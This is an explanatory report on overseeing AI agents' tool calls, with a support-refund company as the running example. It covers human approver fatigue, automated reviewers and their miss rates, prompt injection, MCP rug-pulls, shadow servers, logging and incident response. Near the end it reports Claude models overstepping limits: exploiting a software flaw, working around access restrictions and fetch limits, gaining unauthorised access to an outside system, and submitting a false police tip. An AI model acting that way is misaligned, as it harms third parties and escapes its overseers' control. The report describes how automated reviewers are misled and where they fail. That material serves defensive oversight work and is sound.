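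Being careful in general does not seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%), perhaps because they used agents more, although the difference remained after adjusting for use. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, and its sample was not representative.

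Reviewers who put in effort can also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied considerably. A billing approver could make the same mistake by carefully checking that a refund matches a charge but not whether the customer requested it.

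Warnings help somewhat. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% spotted a problem after a single notice at the start. This rose to 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

### What better evidence can achieve

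The content of the approval request seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, with 20 people using each of four approval screens. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals and nothing else. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

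| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restrictions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

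Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which supports the fuller approval request proposed earlier for refunds. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain, because the plausible effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They also refused 14.2% of the harmless ones, which at 50 refunds a day would mean turning down about seven genuine customers.

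Participants with the plainest screen rejected 45% of harmful requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. Half of the requests in this study were harmful, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. The studies differ in other ways too, but people probably search harder when they keep finding harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk where harmful requests are rare, as they would be in the billing queue.

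### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code does not send every action to the automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, gives the order of the checks, which is roughly as follows:

1. Fixed rules apply first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to a person, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any code at all.
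2. Read-only actions and some routine ones run without review.
3. The reviewer checks most of what remains.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user.

The first version of the reviewer worked in two stages. It made a quick yes-or-no decision that favoured blocking, then reasoned at length only about the actions it had flagged. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through.

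The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. A misguided agent therefore can't argue for its action, and hostile text in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also lacks some useful facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

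OpenAI's Codex runs most of its actions inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer typically sees relevant tool results as well as the user's messages. The tool results let it check more facts, but they may also expose it to an attacker's text.

Neither design transfers directly to customer support, where the request comes from a stranger. A reviewer can't judge whether a refund fits the complaint without seeing the ticket, but reading the ticket exposes it to any instructions the stranger put there. The invented company could instead give its reviewer the refund policy, verified payment records and a complaint type that a model without tools has extracted from the ticket. It would need to measure the reviewer's error rates itself, since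 the published rates come from coding tasks.

### Absolute refusals and the return to manual approval

Auto mode refuses some actions even when the user explicitly asks for them. The main built-in example is sending private code or secrets outside the organisation, which a user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. A user can lift other blocks by naming the exact action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites shared code history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

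Administrators can add their own absolute refusals, but their list replaces the built-in rule against leaking data unless it includes an entry called `$defaults`. Even an absolute refusal works only if the reviewer recognises the action, because the rule is a sentence that a model interprets. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule, which software applies before the reviewer runs.

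After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. This stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through, but it relies on the user being more alert than the testers were. If no person is available, the blocked action does not run. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive refusals, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A person can then approve one retry of the exact action, although the reviewer can still refuse it.

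### How often automated reviewers fail

The study's 11% miss rate is one of several estimates. In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

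After Anthropic made changes prompted by Apollo Research's pilot, auto mode's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The result probably looks better than it should, because it includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making the changes. But Apollo had designed the attacks to defeat the reviewer, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and measured a miss rate of 81.0%.

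OpenAI's reviewer has similar strengths and limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also caught 99.3% of invented prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, exposing secrets or uploading data. But in further testing, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it. OpenAI says the reviewer is not "a deterministic security guarantee".

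A buyer should therefore ask what kind of cases a miss rate was measured on. For the support agent, the relevant cases would be plausible refunds that pass the gateway's rules, and none of these tests included any.

### Which writes should still go to a person

One position is that a person should review every write. A person may know things no automated reviewer can see, such as a promise a colleague made to the customer by phone, and can take responsibility for the decision. Mitchell and colleagues argue that where oversight is weak, organisations should support the people who provide it with breaks, rotation and regular practice at the task without AI. Anthropic conceded in March that its auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

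The main difficulty is volume. Suppose one of the support agent's 1,000 daily writes is harmful, and approvers catch 13.6% of harmful writes. They would spend 58 hours a week to catch about one. An automated reviewer with an 89% detection rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would catch about six a week and raise about 28 false alarms. Those rates come from coding, so this example illustrates the scale and is not a forecast.

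Others would require human approval only for high-stakes writes. Anthropic, for example, promotes auto mode but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. With fewer requests, approvers have more time for each one. But someone has to define "high-stakes" in advance, and small actions can add up, as in the earlier example of ten false reports of missing $90 orders. Approvers who see only rare, difficult cases may also get too little practice to judge them well, as Bainbridge warned.

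The vendors go further and let a model replace routine approval. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval prompts make people less safe because people respond by turning off the controls. In their example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those requests and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

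The strongest objection to automated reviewers is that they tend to repeat their mistakes, whereas a tired human approver might miss a fraudulent refund today and catch the same trick tomorrow. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of auto mode's results against prompt injection. The same request is reasonable for automated reviewers generally, since most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

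A mix of automated and human review is probably best for the invented company. After the gateway applies its rules, an automated reviewer would check the 800 replies and 150 record updates. Both the reviewer and a person would have to approve the 50 refunds. Human approval would take about 25 minutes a day and could catch errors the reviewer misses, since nobody has tested it on refunds. If the approvers turn out to catch almost nothing that the reviewer misses, the company could have them check only unusual refunds.

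### The default may already have changed

Companies that use Claude Code may have switched to automated approval without deciding to. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting in March 2026 as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans but left it optional for enterprises. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

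Claude Code's default mode for enterprise users depends on the software version. Anthropic's documentation says that interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, including when a company reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Earlier versions start enterprise users in manual mode. Manual mode also remains the default for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for current versions running without a user present. Without a user present, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

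Administrators can set a different default or disable auto mode for everyone. They can also keep auto mode and add "ask" rules for particular actions, such as pushing code. A company that needs any of these settings should set them explicitly, because otherwise a software update can change who approves an agent's actions.

### Testing approvers with planted requests

An organisation can measure its own approvers much as Anthropic did, by planting requests that they should reject. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". At the invented company, the gateway could occasionally add a false request to the billing queue. The request would use an invented customer and look like any other, but the gateway would mark it in its own records so that it could never reach the payments server.

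The planted refunds have to pass the gateway's rules, since approvers normally see only requests that do. A good choice would be a $60 refund on a ticket that only asks when a parcel will arrive. The amount and the card are correct, so an approver can catch the problem only by reading the ticket. A refund of $190 for a $19 charge would be a poor choice because rule 3 already blocks it. A second person should confirm beforehand that each planted request deserves rejection.

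Two planted requests a day would make up about 2% of the queue and produce 60 results in 30 working days. They would take about half an hour of staff time in total. If approvers caught 30 of the 60, the company could estimate their detection rate at 50%, give or take 13 percentage points. Comparing the first half of each shift with the second would leave only 30 results in each group, enough to detect a large drop in attention but not a small one. Planting many more requests each day would give faster results but might make approvers unusually alert.

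The company should send the same requests to its automated reviewer and fill in a table like the one from Anthropic's study. The most useful number is how many bad refunds only the person caught. The company also needs both false alarm rates, which it can estimate by having a senior colleague recheck a sample of the genuine refunds that the person or the automated reviewer refused.

A drop in the time approvers spend on each decision can be an early warning. If they take ten seconds instead of thirty and still approve as many requests, they may have stopped reading the tickets. They may also have become faster with practice, so the company should check the planted requests before drawing a conclusion.

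Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure used as a target can stop measuring what it was meant to. Staff who fear a bad score could learn to recognise the planted requests, or start rejecting anything slightly unusual. The company should tell approvers that the tests exist, vary the requests, and keep individual results out of performance reviews. If the team misses most of the planted requests, the company should first try shorter sessions and a clearer approval screen.

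## Keeping the controls working after launch

Planted requests show whether approvers are still paying attention, but the rest of the system can change too. The invented company approved its support agent with one model and particular versions of four servers. A vendor can alter a tool, a provider can update the model, a colleague can add a fifth server, and staff can connect servers that nobody has reviewed. Any of these changes can invalidate the approval without anyone noticing.

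### Changed tools

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a survey of MCP servers on the public internet, describes "rug-pull" attacks, in which a server changes what its tools do after the user has consented to them. A legitimate update can have the same effect. If the company runs the server itself, it can pin the version so that the software changes only when someone chooses to upgrade it.

Staying on one version also means missing security fixes. Bhatt tells Maryland's staff to update server packages promptly, and cites a flaw in one package, mcp-remote, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The company could check for new releases every week, test each one on a copy of its data, and prioritize security fixes.

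The company can't pin the version of a server that a vendor hosts. Instead, the gateway can store each tool's approved name, description, argument schema and annotations, and compare them with what the server sends whenever a client requests the server's tool list. If anything differs, the gateway withholds that tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side. The server's other tools keep working, so a corrected spelling in the reply tool's description wouldn't stop the agent from reading tickets.

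This comparison does not detect code changes that leave a tool's description the same. The payments server could start copying refund details to an analytics firm while the description of its refund tool stayed the same. Repeating the trial run from the original review, perhaps monthly for tier 3, would catch some of these changes, and a contract can require the vendor to announce changes. Maryland relies partly on such announcements, so an unreported change might go unnoticed until the server's annual review.

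### A new model or an extra server

The company repeats the injection test after a model update. To detect updates, it should request an exact model version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request. It could also run 20 of its test scenarios every night. If an update made the agent obey 10% of attacks, there would be an 88% chance that at least one attack succeeded in a night's run. At 1%, the chance would be only 18%, so the nightly run can reveal a serious decline but can't replace the full test.

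The approval should also name the servers that the agent may use together, and the gateway should block any others. Suppose staff correct customer records with a second agent that connects only to the records server, so its sessions are in tier 2. Someone then adds a parcel-tracking server to confirm addresses. The delivery notes on that server include comments from couriers and recipients, so outsiders' text can now reach an agent that updates records, and the session belongs in tier 3. Comparing tool definitions would miss this because neither server has changed. The gateway therefore has to recalculate the tier whenever the set of servers changes.

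### Servers and agents that nobody approved

A gateway cannot control a server that an employee runs on a laptop and connects directly to an agent. Maryland prohibits these "shadow" servers, but someone still has to find them. They are probably common. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server.

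Network monitoring can show that a laptop contacted a model provider, but not which program did so. Canale and Soulis therefore built Agent Detector, which scans a Windows computer every hour for programs that both connect to a known model service and run commands. It also checks installed software, MCP settings and traces of recent use.

The tests covered 12 simulated agents, nine harmless workloads, and three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model. A program counts as flagged in the table if the method caught it in at least three of five runs.

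| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection that runs commands | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any program with a web connection that runs commands | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. A company using these rules would keep interrupting developers who had done nothing wrong.

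Agent Detector got its perfect score under favorable conditions, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after earlier runs of the same tests, and they scanned within seconds of each agent starting. Even then, it caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Because they tested only 12 agents, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

In ordinary use, an hourly scan will often run while an agent isn't connected. Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittently connected agent 40 times at random intervals, and the detector caught it 15 times. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of catching such an agent when it worked all day, but a 38% chance when someone used it for an hour a day. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its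 model through an unlisted relay.

It reads MCP settings only in the user's profile, so it misses servers that developers declare inside a project. The company could find many of these by searching its code repositories for files named `.mcp.json`.

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's policy but doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who install these tools mean well, and that blocking pushes them towards tools the company can't see. A notice is reasonable when someone is trying out a read-only server, but it is too weak to protect payments. For payments, the company should rely on the payments server accepting connections only from the gateway.

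The company also has to remove what it finds, because agents can build scripts and servers that create more tools. Canale and Soulis model this with invented numbers. If the company retires 5% of unapproved tools a month, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month, but if it retires 15%, the total levels off at ten per employee. Nobody has measured how fast agent-made tools multiply, so the model shows only why the removal rate matters.

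### Servers open to the internet

An employee can also put a server on a public cloud platform, where a laptop scan won't find it. In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, package registries and public logs of web certificates, and confirmed 640 working MCP servers. Padilla tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, such as one that let an attacker run database commands. Across all 640 servers, 687 tools could run commands on the host machine without access controls.

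Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but some of these may have required an API key instead, so the share open to everyone may be lower. Bhatt cites a study of 5,200 open-source servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys and 8.5% used OAuth.

The invented company should frequently run the same kind of search for its own name and web addresses. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one search, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about three days later. Padilla attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, though some owners may have taken a server down to fix it. Either way, a quarterly search would miss many servers that were online for only a few days.

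### What a log entry needs

If one of these checks fails, the company needs records to reconstruct what the agent did. Maryland requires each log entry to contain at least the time, the tool and the outcome, and remote servers must send their entries to a central, tamper-resistant log. That minimum would show that a refund was issued at 14:07, but not the amount, the recipient or who authorized it. The company's gateway should record more, as in this entry for the double charge.

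| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Customer 20418, logged in | Whose request the agent was handling |
| Agent session | Support agent, session 7731, exact model version | What else the agent read and did on this ticket |
| Tool | Refund tool, payments server, approved definition 3 | Whether the tool had changed |
| Arguments | $19.00, second charge, original card | What the agent asked for |
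| Policy decision | Passed rules 1 to 3, sent for approval under rule 4 | Why the gateway didn't block the call |
| Approver | Name of the billing employee, 14:06 | Who accepted the refund, and when |
| Outcome | Paid at 14:07, payment reference | Whether the money moved |

The gateway should log everything except the outcome before it forwards the call. If the connection then fails, staff can see from the unfinished entry that they need to look up the refund. The gateway should also log blocked calls, because a run of refused gift-card refunds may be the first sign of an attack.

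### Separating a person's actions from an agent's

An agent that signs in with an employee's account leaves that employee's name on everything it does. Bhatt warns that a browser agent can act on any site where the user is logged in. If such an agent issued a false refund, the company might blame the employee, and a dishonest employee could blame the agent for a false refund they had issued themselves. The company also couldn't disable the account without locking the employee out.

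The support agent should therefore have its own account, with a separate field for the person it is acting for. Cloudflare does something similar for readers by labelling agents' comments.

The same problem can undermine approvals. Agent Detector records a user's acceptance of its notice under the user's identity, but Canale and Soulis point out that any program running as that user could write the same record. If the support agent could use a billing employee's account, it could approve its own refunds. Approvers should confirm with something the agent can't use, such as a physical security key.

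### The privacy cost of monitoring

Detailed logs reveal what staff do as well as what agents do. Canale and Soulis note that hourly findings about an employee's tools form a timeline of when that person works with an agent. They reduce the intrusion by recording the names of tools but never prompts or file contents. The gateway has to record more, because an investigator needs the amount of a refund and the text of a reply. It can still remove passwords and keys from the logs and limit who may read customers' messages.

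In the European Union, employers need a legal basis for this monitoring. Canale and Soulis suggest using the employer's legitimate interest in security rather than consent, which employees can rarely refuse freely. They advise employers to assume that hourly scans require a data protection impact assessment. French employers with at least 50 staff must also inform and consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor employees.

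Deleting logs early protects privacy, but it can also destroy the evidence before anyone knows there is something to investigate.

### A false police tip found after 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

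In one case, an automated test told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, posing as someone who might have seen a person near the scene. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A policy that denied every action by default would not have had this gap.

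According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so a filter that Anthropic didn't control limited the harm.

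A longer delay in noticing a problem can do much more harm when an agent keeps repeating an action. The support agent can refund up to $2,000 a day, so an attack that used the whole allowance every day could take $2,000 if staff noticed it the same day and $144,000 if they took 72 days. If 1% of the agent's 150 daily record updates were wrong, 108 customers would have incorrect records after 72 days.

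Another case took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity but missed the set that contained this case. The company found the case in August and then searched 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

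If logs had been deleted after 30 days, investigators would have found no record of either of these incidents in them. The invented company could keep the structured fields for a year and the text of customers' messages for 90 days, and keep both longer for any session under investigation. It would lose some evidence about incidents discovered late, but it would hold far less private text.

The company can also search its logs every day instead of waiting for a complaint. A script could compare the payment system's refunds with the gateway's log entries, since a refund without an entry must have bypassed the gateway or its log. Some checks can run before a tool call does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

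### Responding to an incident

Maryland gives state staff a short procedure for a server that may have acted maliciously, taken unauthorised actions or exposed sensitive data:

1. Disconnect the AI client from the MCP server.
2. Preserve the logs and configuration files, and do not investigate or repair anything alone.
3. Contact the state's security operations centre within one hour, at any time of day.
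4. Write down the task, what the agent did, and which systems and data it affected.

The centre then analyses the evidence, notifies the people affected and decides whether regulators need a report. The hour starts when someone suspects a problem, so a rule like this could not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip.

The invented company should add a step for revoking credentials. Maryland includes this in its instructions for personal devices but not in the general procedure. An attacker who has copied a client's token can still use it elsewhere after that client is disconnected. Some tokens also keep working until they expire, so someone should try a harmless call and confirm that the server refuses it. Staff should cancel pending approvals and hold unsent replies.

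Staff reverse the agent's writes after the security team has copied the evidence. The log lists every write in the affected sessions, and an ordinary script can restore old values in customer records. The script should change a record only if the agent's value is still there, or it could overwrite a correction the customer has made since. Staff also have to contact any customers who received a false reply or a wrong refund. If a parcel is about to leave for a false address, the warehouse can hold it without altering any evidence.

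### What an auditor should ask for

Written policies don't prove that the controls work, so an auditor should ask for demonstrations. For example, the auditor can take a sample of servers and assign their risk tiers again without looking at the original decisions. The invented company has only four servers, so the auditor can check them all. At a company with 27 servers, three of them in the wrong tier, a random sample of eight would have about a 67% chance of including at least one of the three.

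The auditor should also watch the company attempt a call that its policy forbids, such as a refund to a gift card for an invented customer. The gateway should block the call and log it. The company should then send the same call directly to the payments server, which should also reject it.

To test the log, the auditor should pick a refund from the payment system's records and trace it back to the approver, the policy decision and the customer's ticket. Picking one from the gateway's log would never reveal a refund that the log had missed.

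A shutdown drill measures the time between the order to stop the agent and its last successful write. The support agent makes about 42 writes an hour if it works around the clock, so every ten minutes of delay allows about seven more writes. At least one drill should take place at night or on a weekend, when the person who knows how to revoke the credentials may be unavailable.

Finally, the auditor should ask for a list of exceptions, such as a server that still uses an API key or a tool that runs without its usual approval. Each exception needs a reason, a named owner and an expiry date. Maryland reviews its exceptions for API keys every year and doesn't renew one if the vendor has since added OAuth. The auditor should test whether a few expired exceptions still work, because access continues after the expiry date unless a person or an automated process removes it.
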